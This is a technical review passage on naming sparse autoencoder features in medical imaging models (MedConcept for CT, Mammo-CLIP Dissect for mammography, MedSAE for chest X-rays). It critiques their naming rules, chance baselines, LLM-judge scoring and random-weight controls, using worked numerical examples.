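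An option like NONE also needs a clear meaning. In SNO-PI's training data, it covers every phrase that an annotator left unlinked, for any reason. Annotators coded every occurrence of the abbreviation "pcp" in 32 notes and none in 38 others, although the vocabulary was the same. A model trained on this data learns the annotators' habits along with the limits of SNOMED CT. To measure a coverage gap, a researcher has to record separately that a phrase names a clinical finding and that no term fits it.

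## MedConcept: naming CT features by the nearest UMLS term

MedConcept, which Haque and colleagues published in April 2026, starts from a feature's decoder vector, whereas the linkers in the previous section start from a written phrase. MedConcept named every feature, but its naming rule would do so even if the model had learned nothing about medicine.

### From a CT scan to a named feature

The method has four steps:

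1. Merlin turns each abdominal CT scan into one vector. Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Merlin*, trained the model on 15,331 scans from their hospital, together with the patients' diagnosis codes and radiology reports. Training moved each scan's vector towards the vector of its own report and away from those of other reports.
2. An SAE learns features from these vectors, with a separate SAE for each of the two datasets.
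3. The researchers build a list of terms. They queried the UMLS for anatomical and disease terms with their synonyms, then asked ChatGPT to add more synonyms.
4. Merlin's text encoder turns each term into a vector, and each feature takes the name of the nearest one.

For feature $j$ with decoder vector $\mathbf{w}_j$ and term $i$ with text vector $\mathbf{e}_i$, the last step computes the cosine similarity

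$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{w}_j^\top \mathbf{e}_i}{\|\mathbf{w}_j\|_2\,\|\mathbf{e}_i\|_2}$$

and chooses the term with the highest value. Feature 3 of the toy SAE in the first section had the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8). If the text vector for "ascites" is (0.8, 0.6) and the one for "liver" is (1, 0), the cosines are 0.96 and 0.60, and the feature becomes "ascites". Without "ascites" on the list, it becomes "liver". If the list held only "gallstone", at (0.8, −0.6), the cosine would be exactly 0 and the feature would become "gallstone".

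MedConcept names features with a word or phrase, not a UMLS concept unique identifier (CUI). Some of the names may come from ChatGPT rather than the UMLS, and Haque and colleagues don't describe linking those names to UMLS concepts.

The size of the term list is unclear. According to the paper, the SAE has as many features as the list has terms, and twice as many features as the image vector has numbers. If the image vector comes from Merlin's joint embedding space, where image and text vectors both have 512 numbers, there would be 1,024 features and 1,024 terms. If it comes from Merlin's last hidden layer, which is 2,048 numbers wide, there would be 4,096 of each. The decoder vectors would then be longer than the text vectors, and comparing them would take a conversion that the paper doesn't mention.

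### Discover-then-Name

The naming rule comes from work on ordinary photographs. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 8,192 features on vectors from CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a joint embedding space. They then named each feature after the nearest word in that space, choosing from the 20,000 most frequent English words.

They also asked people whether the names were right. For each of 15 features, 22 participants saw twelve images that strongly activated it and rated whether the images had something in common and whether the name described it. Five of the features came from the 2,000 with the highest cosines, five from the middle and five from the lowest 2,000. Ratings for consistency fell as the cosine fell, and people could find no common theme for some features in the lowest group. Fifteen features is a small sample, but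 the result suggests that the cosine is worth reporting with the name.

Rao and colleagues also tested changes to the word list. Two features had both been named "bridges", though one was active on arch bridges and the other on suspension bridges. When they added those two phrases to the list, each feature received the right one. When they removed the bridge word, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and a well-known suspension bridge, respectively. A medical word list could produce similar errors. Without "ascites", a feature for abdominal fluid might be named "cirrhosis" or "paracentesis" (draining the fluid with a needle). Either name would look sensible to a physician but would be false for many of the patients.

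Rao and colleagues also compared their feature names with attributes that people had assigned to photographs, after dropping features whose cosine similarity fell below a cut-off and merging features with the same name. The overlap with the human labels was 18.3%, compared with 22.0% when they skipped the SAE and compared each image directly with the attribute words. Haque and colleagues do not describe a cut-off, merging or a direct comparison of this kind, and they list validation by clinicians as future work.

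### How good the best match is by chance

A cosine has to be judged against the best value that chance would produce, and that value grows with the length of the list. Suppose the decoder vector and the $N$ term vectors all point in random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions. The cosine between any two of them then averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.044 for $d = 512$. The probability that one cosine exceeds a value $t$ is roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$, so among $N$ terms the expected number above $t$ is about $N e^{-dt^2/2}$. The best match lies near the point where this number falls to 1:

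$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{d}}$$

With $N = 4{,}096$ and $d = 512$, this gives $\sqrt{16.64/512} \approx 0.18$, which slightly overestimates the true average of about 0.16. For a list of 1,024 terms, the same formula gives 0.16, so the uncertainty about the size of MedConcept's list makes little difference.

The cosine between a random feature and its nearest term is therefore four times the standard deviation, which would look impressive for a term chosen in advance. Picking the best examples raises the cosine expected by chance even further. With 4,096 random features, there are 16.8 million feature-term pairs, and the best would reach about 0.25.

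Real vectors are not evenly spread, so the chance level for Merlin may be quite different. If its vectors varied mainly along 50 directions instead of 512, the formula would give 0.58. Tight groups of synonyms lower the chance level, because ten nearly identical vectors are only slightly more likely than one to produce a close match by chance.

Text vectors also tend to share a direction. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that image and text vectors in such models occupy two separate cones. Suppose every term vector is 0.8 times a common direction plus 0.6 times its own random direction. A feature with a cosine of 0.5 to the common direction will then have a best match of about 0.49, with 0.40 from the common direction and 0.09 from the random one, even though neither direction has any medical content.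 A feature with a cosine of −0.5 to the common direction will have a best match of about −0.31 and will still receive a name. The common direction adds the same amount to every term's cosine, so it doesn't change which term is chosen, but it makes the cosine itself hard to interpret.

A researcher can measure the chance level by drawing random directions with the same overall spread as the real decoder vectors and finding the nearest term for each. Haque and colleagues report neither this comparison nor the cosine similarities of their matches, so readers can't tell how many of their names are better than chance.

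### Shared names and added synonyms

Haque and colleagues made the number of features equal to the number of terms so that each feature would match exactly one concept. Each feature does get exactly one name, but nothing stops several features from choosing the same one. Here is an invented case with three of each:

| | liver | ascites | gallstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | **0.31** | 0.22 | 0.12 |
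| Feature B | **0.27** | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Feature C | **0.24** | 0.08 | 0.23 |

All three features are named "liver", and the other two terms go unused. If each of 4,096 features got a random name from a list of 4,096 terms, about 1,500 terms would go unused and about 63% of the features would share a name with at least one other feature.

An algorithm could choose the one-to-one assignment of terms to features that maximises total similarity. In the table, it would name the features "liver", "ascites" and "gallstone", which looks better. But it would have to use every term, including terms for things the model never learned, and it would give different names to features that respond to the same finding.

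Adding synonyms may improve the matches, but it also raises the chance level slightly. Merlin learned from reports, and a radiologist is more likely to write "free fluid" than "hydroperitoneum", so a synonym in the style of a report may lie closer to the right feature. Four times as many independent terms would raise the chance level from 0.18 to 0.19.

Uneven synonym counts are a bigger concern. If "ascites" appears under five names and a rare liver disease under one, ascites has up to five chances to be the nearest term. The advantage shrinks when the five vectors lie close together, but it doesn't disappear. Two features for the same fluid can also be named "ascites" and "peritoneal effusion" and look like two discoveries, unless the researcher maps both names back to one CUI. And if the number of features has to equal the number of terms, each synonym that ChatGPT adds makes the SAE larger,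 so the vocabulary influences which features the SAE learns.

### The gap between image and text vectors

The naming rule assumes that an image feature for ascites points in roughly the same direction as the word "ascites". In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on four models of everyday photographs. They trained one SAE on image vectors and another on caption vectors, then matched image features with text features that were active on the same image-caption pairs. One match, for baseball, had a cosine of only 0.58, and another, for policemen, had 0.50. Even the features most consistently active together did not, as a group, point in the same direction.

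A cosine of 0.5 is far above 0.18, so the right term would easily beat unrelated terms, but it could lose to a related one. If the image feature for ascites has a cosine of 0.50 with "ascites" and 0.52 with "cirrhosis", the rule would name the feature "cirrhosis". Lee and colleagues found that the mismatch varies from pair to pair, so it could reorder the terms, whereas a gap that shifted all texts by the same amount would leave the ranking nearly intact. As far as the published work on MedConcept shows, nobody has repeated their measurement on Merlin.

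Some image features may have no counterpart in text. Dhimoïla and colleagues found that some features in the models they studied were active only on images and others only on text, and that these features accounted for the gap between the two cones. On CT, an image-only feature might respond to image noise or to the way the scanner reconstructs a slice, which reports seldom mention, but MedConcept would still give it a medical name.

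The wording of the terms also matters. When Blankemeier and colleagues use Merlin to detect a finding without further training, they compare the scan with phrases for its presence, such as "large volume ascites present", and phrases for its absence, such as "no ascites". The scan counts as positive if it is closer on average to the first group. This comparison mostly cancels out what the two groups share, including the topic of ascites. MedConcept compares each feature with single terms, without this contrast. Reports often mention ascites to rule it out, so the vector for the word alone may represent the topic more than the presence of fluid. MedConcept could therefore give the name "ascites" to a feature that is active when there is no ascites.

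Merlin's performance also depends on the form of its training text. Its average F1 for 30 findings was 0.741 when training included reports split into short sections by organ, and 0.656 when training used only whole reports. The short sections resemble the phrases used in testing, but a one-word UMLS term is even shorter than those phrases.

Other work suggests that a finding can be present in the image vector even when the text direction points somewhat away from it. In *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders*, Nooralahzadeh, Bogensperger and colleagues (2026) studied Pillar-0, a model for chest CT. For each of 18 findings, they used labelled scans to choose the ten most informative of the 1,152 numbers in the model's image vector. The ten numbers reached an average AUROC of 0.798, while text prompts reached 0.682 on the same image vectors. AUROC is the probability that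 a scan with the finding ranks above a scan without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The ten numbers were raw values from the image vector, not SAE features.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also ran their method on Merlin and reached 0.839 for 30 abdominal findings, so the vectors that MedConcept starts from contain a good deal of clinical information. Their comparison with text prompts is less useful because it compares the F1 for prompts (0.647) from Merlin's test at an outside hospital with a result on Merlin's own dataset.

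### Aligned, Unaligned and Uncertain

To check the names, Haque and colleagues compared them with the patient's own radiology report. For each scan they took the names of the most active features, usually the top 25, and gave each name and the report to MedGemma, Google's medical language model. MedGemma assigned probabilities to three verdicts, and the most probable one counted:

- Aligned, if the report supports the name.
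- Unaligned, if the report contradicts the name or gives no support for it.
- Uncertain, if the report is ambiguous.

Each verdict's score is the fraction of names that receive it. If 8 of a patient's 25 names are Aligned, 15 are Unaligned and 2 are Uncertain, the scores are 0.32, 0.60 and 0.08.

The Aligned score works like precision for one patient, measuring the share of names that fit the report. It doesn't measure recall, so if the report describes ascites and no active feature has that name, the score doesn't change. Synonyms can inflate it, because "ascites", "peritoneal effusion" and "free fluid" would count as three successes for one finding. Since "Unaligned" covers both names the report contradicts and names it doesn't support, a low score can mean that the names are wrong or that the report is short.

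### Results on MerlinPlus and AbdomenAtlas 3.0

| Dataset | Scans | Median Aligned, top 25 names | Other verdicts, top 25 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| MerlinPlus | 25,494 | about 0.30–0.35 | Uncertain typically below 0.1 |
| AbdomenAtlas 3.0 | 9,262 | below 0.1 | Unaligned above 0.8 |

On a typical MerlinPlus scan, the report supported about eight of the 25 names, and more than half were probably Unaligned. On a typical AbdomenAtlas scan, the report supported at most two. When Haque and colleagues extended the list to 35 names, the Aligned score on MerlinPlus fell moderately. Raising MedGemma's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, from 0 to 0.5 made almost no difference. This shows that the judge's answers are consistent, but not that they are correct.

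Haque and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to the reports, because radiologists leave things out and the AbdomenAtlas reports are less dense and have a different style. They also cite the limits of their vocabulary and possible mismatches between image and text in Merlin.

The makeup of the AbdomenAtlas reports supports the first explanation. Bassi, Yavuz and colleagues (2025) produced them in *RadGPT* from tumour outlines that radiologists had checked, using a fixed template and a language model. The reports cover liver, kidney and pancreatic tumours and a few other observations, such as a fatty liver or an enlarged spleen. They average about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 390 for the findings sections in Merlin's dataset, although the two counts may split words differently. Only 3,955 of the 9,262 scans show a tumour. A feature that correctly detected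 gallstones or ascites would usually be classed as Unaligned here.

But the two datasets differ in more than their reports. Bassi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merlin Plus*, describe MerlinPlus as the Merlin dataset with added tumour outlines, patient identifiers and scan dates. Merlin was trained on about 60% of that dataset, so for most MerlinPlus scans it had already learned to match the image to the same report that MedGemma later used as the reference. Haque and colleagues don't mention excluding those scans. The AbdomenAtlas scans come from 138 other institutions, and Merlin's F1 fell from 0.741 to 0.647 when Blankemeier and colleagues tested it at an outside hospital. Its vectors may be less accurate on AbdomenAtlas, which would make the names worse.

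The vocabulary explanation doesn't compete with the idea that the names are wrong, because each missing term leads to a false match.

Sparse reports are also a weak explanation for the Unaligned names on MerlinPlus. Haque and colleagues write that in their median examples these names often referred to procedures or rare findings. Radiologists omit normal organs and minor observations, but they seldom leave out a rare finding they see, so many of those names are probably wrong. Sparse reports may well explain most of the difference between the two datasets, while wrong names explain much of the low score on the higher-scoring one.

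Two simple tests would help separate the explanations. One is to delete everything from the MerlinPlus reports except the topics that AbdomenAtlas covers, then score the same names again. If the median Aligned score fell from about 0.33 to below 0.1, thin reports would be enough to explain the difference. The other is to score only the AbdomenAtlas names that every report records as present or absent, such as "liver tumour" or "enlarged spleen", so that an Unaligned verdict would be a real disagreement.

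### How "liver" scores well on any feature

An Aligned score also needs a baseline, because some names fit almost every patient. Suppose 9,800 of 10,000 abdominal reports describe the liver and 400 describe ascites. A meaningless feature that is active on 200 scans chosen at random would be Aligned on about 196 of them (98%) if it were named "liver", but on only about 8 (4%) if it were named "ascites". Recall would show the problem, since the feature is active on only 2% of the scans whose reports describe the liver, but MedConcept's scores don't include recall.

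The same effect can produce a reasonably good score for a whole patient. Suppose 8 of the top 25 names are common anatomical terms that 95% of reports support, and the other 17 are specific findings. The invented figures below compare uninformative features with features that carry some information about the patient.

| | Specific names supported by the patient's own report | Aligned score, own report | Aligned score, another patient's report |
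|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative features | 3% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Informative features | 20% | 0.44 | 0.32 |

In the first row, the common terms contribute 8 × 0.95 = 7.6 supported names and the specific terms contribute 17 × 0.03 = 0.5, so about 8.1 of the 25 names are supported. That score of 0.32 is within the range that Haque and colleagues report for MerlinPlus, even though the names have nothing to do with the patient. If AbdomenAtlas reports mentioned only two of the eight anatomical terms, the same names would score about 0.08 there, which also matches the published result.

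These figures show that the published medians are consistent with MedConcept's names being either informative or uninformative. The best-scoring examples in the paper include specific terms such as ascites, but Haque and colleagues chose those examples for their high scores. The paper reports no baseline with shuffled names, random terms or another patient's report. It varies only the temperature and the number of names, and neither change breaks the link between the names and the patient.

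The missing baselines would require no new data. Scoring each patient's names against a different patient's report would show how much of the 0.30 to 0.35 is specific to the patient. Shuffling the names among the features would test the naming step. If the shuffled names scored as well as the originals, choosing the nearest term would have added nothing to the score.

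## Mammo-CLIP Dissect and MedSAE: naming features by the images that activate them

MedConcept names a feature from the direction of its decoder vector, without using the scans that activate it. Two projects from autumn 2025 start from the images instead. Mammo-CLIP Dissect ranks mammograms by how strongly they activate one unit of a network, then looks for the term that best fits the top-ranked images. MedSAE compares features for chest X-rays with diagnostic labels and has a language model describe the images that activate them. These images are more direct evidence that a feature responds to the named concept, but the evidence is weak when two things usually appear in the same image, because either could be activating the feature.

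### The mammography term list

*Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues, 2025) names the neurons of Mammo-CLIP, a model trained on mammograms and their reports. Neurons are the network's own units, as opposed to SAE features. Each neuron produces a map of values over the image, and the paper averages this map to get one activation per mammogram. The same scoring works for SAE features.

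They compiled a list of 763 terms with two radiologists. The 369 mammography terms come from BI-RADS (the standard system for reporting breast imaging), the findings and template-written reports in the public VinDr-Mammo dataset, and the radiologists themselves. These terms cover anatomy, location, findings, interpretations and follow-up. The other 394 are everyday words for materials, nature, objects and colours.

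The terms come without UMLS codes, so anyone who wants codes would have to link the terms to UMLS afterwards. The list also includes terms that cannot be confirmed from a single mammogram, such as "stable calcification", which means a calcium deposit that hasn't changed since an earlier examination.

### Scoring a neuron against each term

The scoring method comes from Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, who developed it for everyday photographs. It has three steps:

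1. A model with a joint embedding space compares every test image with every term. For each image $x$, a softmax turns the similarities into probabilities $p(t \mid x)$ that sum to 1 over the list.
2. The researcher records the neuron's activation on every test image and ranks the images.
3. Each term receives a score for how well it fits the neuron's top 100 images, compared with how well it fits the top images of the other neurons.

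Let $w_k(x)$ be the weight of image $x$ for neuron $k$. Oikarinen and Weng's weights fall from 0.998 for the strongest image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and are zero for the rest. The fit of term $t$ to neuron $k$ is a product over the images:

$$F_k(t) = \prod_{x} \big[1 - w_k(x) + w_k(x)\,p(t \mid x)\big]$$

The score, called SoftWPMI, is

$$s_k(t) = \log F_k(t) - \lambda \log \bar{F}(t)$$

where $\bar{F}(t)$ is the average fit of the term over all neurons in the layer. Both papers set $\lambda$ to 1, so the score is the logarithm of the neuron's fit divided by the average fit. If all the weights were exactly 1, a single image with a probability near zero would rule a term out. Weights slightly below 1 prevent this.

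A toy example has four mammograms, three terms and two neurons. The probabilities are:

| | "breast tissue" | "calcification" | "implant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms A and B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Mammograms C and D | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Neuron 1 responds most to A and then B, and neuron 2 to C and then D. The first image has a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.8. For neuron 1, the fit of "calcification" is (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.37 × 0.44 = 0.163. The other terms work the same way:

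| | "breast tissue" | "calcification" | "implant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to neuron 1 | 0.435 | 0.163 | 0.053 |
| Fit to neuron 2 | 0.435 | 0.053 | 0.163 |
| Average fit | 0.435 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| Score for neuron 1 | 0 | **0.41** | −0.71 |

"Breast tissue" fits best, but it fits both neurons equally well, so its score is zero and neuron 1 is labeled "calcification". Dividing by the average avoids the problem that "liver" caused for MedConcept. The method still has no option for "none of these", because the probabilities for each image must sum to 1 over the list.

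Oikarinen and Weng tested the score on the output neurons of a photograph classifier, where each neuron's correct name is the class it stands for. SoftWPMI named 95% of the neurons correctly from a list of the 1,000 classes. Cosine similarity between a neuron's activations and each term's image similarities named 16% correctly. (MedConcept uses a different cosine, between a decoder vector and a text vector.) With test images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with different classes, SoftWPMI's accuracy fell to 46%.

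The method named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons using CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs. It can evidently infer a name from images that only resemble the concept. This helps when the inference is right, but it also means the method can assign a term that no test image shows.

Hidden neurons, which have no official names, were harder. Two evaluators compared each neuron's assigned name with the ten images that activated it most strongly, and gave 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for a mismatch. The average score was 0.655.

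### Which terms the mammography network matched

Salahuddin and colleagues counted a term as learned if its score reached the average of all scores in the layer. They report 298 learned terms and 465 that the network did not learn, 129 of them about mammography. The split by type follows from those figures:

| Type of term | On the list | Learned | Share learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 369 | 240 | 65% |
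| Everyday words | 394 | 58 | 15% |
| All | 763 | 298 | 39% |

The network clearly favours mammography terms. But the threshold is lenient because it is the average score, which some scores will always reach, even in a layer that has learned nothing. Oikarinen and Weng instead used human ratings to set their cut-off. Evaluators gave names above it an average rating of 0.75, compared with 0.53 for names below it.

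The everyday words serve as an accidental control because most of them, except perhaps a few such as colours, describe nothing in a mammogram. If mammography terms that the network hadn't learned passed at the same 15% rate, some of the 240 matches would also be spurious.

After removing variants of learned terms, Salahuddin and colleagues were left with 54 terms that the network had missed, 24 of which belong to ultrasound or MRI. Rejecting these terms, such as "radial folds", is correct for a network that processes only mammograms. Six others concern architectural distortion, a clinically important finding in which breast tissue looks pulled out of shape. Salahuddin and colleagues suggest that the network missed it because it is subtle and rare in the training data.

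Neuron 242 shows how a partly correct name can arise. Its five best-matching terms all contain "calcification", and the five mammograms that activate it most strongly all show calcifications. A radiologist confirmed three of the terms on those images. Another, "secretory calcification", was not visible on any of them, and the last, "stable calcification", cannot be judged from one examination. Salahuddin and colleagues suspect that the method responds to the keyword rather than the whole phrase. The name "calcification" would have been safe, but each added adjective needs its own evidence.

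Neuron 451 seems to detect breast implants, since four of the five images that activate it most show them. But Salahuddin and colleagues tested this neuron on only 84 images, half of them with implants. A neuron unresponsive to implants would have at least four implant images in its top five about 18% of the time, so in a layer with hundreds of neurons, many would do so by chance. Four of the neuron's top five terms also mention implants, which supports this reading, but one of them is "peri-implant fluid", which mammograms cannot show.

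Salahuddin and colleagues also compared Mammo-CLIP with a network trained on everyday photographs, which matched far fewer terms of both types. However, they changed the scoring model along with the network. The replacement scoring model combines an image encoder trained on photographs with a text encoder trained on biomedical text, and they describe no training to align the two encoders' embeddings. Its similarity scores between images and terms may be close to meaningless, so the low count could reflect the scoring rather than the network.

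Salahuddin and colleagues kept the scoring model fixed in a second comparison. They trained Mammo-CLIP further to classify suspicious calcifications, and its last layer gained seven terms for the form of calcifications. Several of these, such as "eggshell calcification" and "skin calcification", describe benign types, and the layer lost "amorphous calcification", which can indicate cancer. The change might have occurred because benign deposits are often larger and denser, or because of the keyword effect.

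### MedSAE: correlations with 14 labels

*MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) trained an SAE on MedCLIP, a model that embeds chest X-rays and reports in a shared space. MedCLIP's image vector has 512 numbers, and the SAE has 16 times as many features, or 8,192. About 30% are dead, meaning they never activate, which leaves roughly 5,700.

The labels come from CheXpert, a large public set of chest X-rays. Its 14 labels include pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), pleural effusion and "support devices". Renzulli and colleagues used a balanced set with 200 images per label. They computed the Pearson correlation $\rho_{i,j}$ between the activation of feature $i$ and label $j$, which is 1 for a perfect positive linear relationship, 0 for no linear relationship, and −1 for a perfect negative one.

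They then measured how far each feature concentrates on one label. They turned the absolute correlations into shares that sum to 1 and computed the entropy of the shares:

$$p_{i,j} = \frac{|\rho_{i,j}|}{\sum_{l} |\rho_{i,l}|}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{i,j} \log_2 p_{i,j}$$

Entropy is 0 bits if a feature correlates with only one label. It reaches its maximum, $\log_2 14 \approx 3.81$ bits, if the feature correlates equally with all 14. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of labels. For example, if there were only three labels, with correlations of 0.30, 0.10 and −0.10, the shares would be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The entropy would then be 1.37 bits, or 2.6 effective labels.

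The average fell from 2.38 bits for MedCLIP's raw numbers to 2.25 bits for the SAE features, or from about 5.2 to 4.8 effective labels out of a possible 14. The improvement is small, and the average SAE feature is still far from having a single label.

The measure also has two flaws. It ignores the strength of the correlations, so correlations of 0.03, 0.01 and −0.01 would also give 1.37 bits, although that feature has almost nothing to do with any label. The other flaw concerns negative correlations. Renzulli and colleagues describe the labels as one-hot, which normally means that each image has exactly one. In that case, a perfect pneumothorax feature, active on all 200 pneumothorax images and no others, has a correlation of 1 with pneumothorax and −1/13 with each of the other labels. Because the formula drops the minus signs, pneumothorax gets a share of only one half, and the other 13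 labels get 1/26 each:

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 2 + 13 \times \tfrac{1}{26}\log_2 26 \approx 2.85 \text{ bits}$$

This perfect feature would have 7.2 effective labels, more than the average for either the SAE or raw MedCLIP, so lower entropy is not a reliable sign of a single meaning. Counting only positive correlations would make the perfect feature's entropy 0, as it should be.

### MedGemma's names and the detection test

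Fourteen labels are too few to name thousands of features, and a fixed medical vocabulary would leave out much of what a feature can respond to in an X-ray. Renzulli and colleagues therefore let MedGemma, the model that judged MedConcept's names, write the names freely. Its instructions allow names for diseases, anatomical abnormalities, image artifacts, patient position, exposure and medical devices.

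For each feature, MedGemma received the 15 images that activate it most strongly and 15 from the middle of the ranking. The middle images matter because names that suited the top 0.1% of a neuron's images often related only loosely to images within the top 1% or 5%, as Oikarinen and Weng found in the neurons they studied.

Renzulli and colleagues then tested each name with MedGemma. They gave it the name, a longer description, 30 random images that activate the feature and 30 that don't, and asked it to mark the images that show the concept. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. For the SAE, 21 different names had an accuracy above 70%, compared with two for raw MedCLIP.

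The SAE has about 5,700 live features, while MedCLIP has 512 numbers. If Renzulli and colleagues tested them all, 0.37% of the SAE's features (21) and 0.39% of MedCLIP's numbers (two) got good names. The SAE would then have produced more good names, but not at a higher rate. The researchers removed duplicate names, so more than 21 SAE features may have scored above 70%.

Chance also explains some of the 21 passes. A judge who guesses on 60 images has about a 0.13% probability of getting at least 42 right, or 70%, so guessing on 5,700 features would produce seven or eight passes. Guessing would give fewer than one feature an accuracy of 75% or more, but four of the 21 reached that level, so chance is unlikely to explain the best names. Names that scored close to 70% need a second test on new images.

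Testing on an equal mix of active and silent images can also hide low recall. An average live feature is active on roughly 0.3% of images, or 300 out of 100,000. Suppose MedGemma, given the name "right-sided pleural effusion", correctly classifies 70% of the active images and 70% of the silent ones. Over all 100,000 images, it would report an effusion on 210 of the active images and about 29,900 of the silent ones. If those answers are right, the feature is active on fewer than 1% of the images that show an effusion. Either the feature responds to something much narrower than the name, or MedGemma reports effusions that aren't there, and the 70% accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two.

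### From 21 names to UMLS codes

Several of the names correspond at least partly to UMLS concepts. The table below uses broad concepts, and a linker might find narrower ones for some details.

| Feature | MedGemma's name, shortened | Accuracy | Broad UMLS concepts | Details without a code here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3826 | Pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly | 0.73 | C0034063, C0018800 | None |
| 4728 | Cardiomegaly with pulmonary edema | 0.70 | C0018800, C0034063 | None |
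| 817 | Right pleural effusion with loculations | 0.73 | C0032227 | Side, loculation |
| 2320 | Right pleural effusion, possible loculations | 0.75 | C0032227 | Side, loculation, doubt |
| 1859 | Large left pleural effusion, possible loculation | 0.73 | C0032227 | Size, side, loculation, doubt |
| 283 | Right pneumothorax, subcutaneous emphysema, lines or tubes | 0.73 | C0032326, C0038536 | Side, devices |

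Pulmonary edema is fluid in the lungs, cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart and subcutaneous emphysema is air under the skin.

The names of features 3826 and 4728 list the same two findings in reverse order, so both features receive the same pair of codes. Removing names with duplicate wording left some that mean the same thing. Nine of the 21 names mention edema and five mention pleural effusion. The SAE may have spread these conditions over several features, or MedGemma may reuse a few stock phrases for patterns it cannot tell apart. Giving MedGemma the name of feature 3826 and testing that name on the images for feature 4728 would help show which is true. If the name fits both sets of images equally well, it doesn't describe what distinguishes the two features.

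A name that joins two findings also needs more evidence than one test provides. MedGemma can do well with the name "pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly" even if the feature responds only to the enlarged heart, because many patients have both conditions. The code for pulmonary edema would then be wrong. Testing the feature on patients who have only one of the two conditions would show which code fits.

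Broad codes create the opposite problem of giving different features the same code. Features 817 and 1859 appear to detect effusions on opposite sides of the chest, but both map to C0032227. Two of the 21 names describe a normal X-ray, which has no suitable code in a list of diseases.

### When a chest drain looks like pneumothorax

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, but the air can appear as a faint dark rim. In the invented example below, 2,800 X-rays have complete labels, and a feature is active whenever a drain is visible.

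| | Drain visible, feature active | No drain, feature silent |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 120 | 80 |
| No pneumothorax | 80 | 2,520 |

The feature's correlation with pneumothorax is 0.57, and its precision and recall are both 60%. CheXpert has no label for drains, only "support devices", which also covers pacemakers, breathing tubes and other equipment. If 1,200 of the 2,800 X-rays show some device, the feature's correlation with that label is only 0.32. The feature is therefore matched to pneumothorax, which is wrong, because pneumothorax is about as common as the drain, while "support devices" also applies to many X-rays without one.

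A detection test might not reveal the mistake. MedGemma would detect pneumothorax on many of the active images and few of the silent ones, so the name would score well. The mistake shows in the 80 images with a pneumothorax but no drain, because the feature is silent on all of them. These images also matter clinically, because patients with an untreated pneumothorax are the ones who most need an alert.

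MedSAE's feature 283, whose name combines pneumothorax with "multiple lines/tubes", could be a real case of this kind. Three more of the 21 names include both a lung finding and a central line or cardiac device. Co-occurrence also caused naming errors when CLIP-Dissect was used on photographs. Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron named "zebra" that probably detects stripes, and another named "underwater" that probably detects blue.

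Location can sometimes separate the two candidates, because the drain and the trapped air occupy different parts of the image. In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) trained an SAE on small patches of mammograms from Mammo-CLIP. The strongest features for masses and suspicious calcifications often lined up with the marked lesions, but Nakka also found confounding factors that influenced the model's decisions.

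### SAEs on random-weight networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing. If a researcher trains an SAE on it, names the features in the same way and gets scores as good as those for the trained network, the scores are not evidence that the trained network learned the concepts.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models and on versions with random weights, then had a larger language model describe 100 features from each SAE. The judge saw texts with some words marked and decided whether the marked words activate the feature. In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, especially for the larger models. Scores were near chance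 only in a further control that gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred.

A random network still gives the same word a consistent vector, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word and a judge can recognise it. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few words at every layer, whereas features from trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers. A device with a bright outline on an X-ray might be similarly easy to pick up without training, but we can't infer that from text models alone.

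Random networks scored much lower in the closest medical test, but on different measures. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used 909,873 two-dimensional CT and MRI images in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*. They trained SAEs on BiomedParse (a biomedical imaging model), DINOv3 (a general one) and a copy of BiomedParse with random weights.

| Measure | BiomedParse | DINOv3 | Random weights |
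|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (R², where 1 is perfect) | 0.890–0.941 | 0.649–0.841 | 0.587–0.915 |
| Monosemanticity score | 0.036–0.394 | 0.356–0.714 | 0.038–0.202 |

Each range covers 32 SAE settings. The monosemanticity score multiplies the similarity of the sets of organs visible in the ten images that most strongly activate a feature by a measure of how few different organs those images show. Reconstruction was also good with random weights, so a low reconstruction error is little evidence that features are meaningful. On tasks such as recognising anatomy, the random features reached an AUROC of only 0.606–0.651, while the best SAEs on the trained models kept at least 90% of the full vectors' AUROC of 0.91.

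Wesp and colleagues conclude that monosemanticity comes from training. Their evidence is convincing for DINOv3, whose lowest score with trained weights is above its highest with random weights. For BiomedParse, the two ranges overlap, so a poorly chosen SAE on a trained medical model can score no better than one on random weights.

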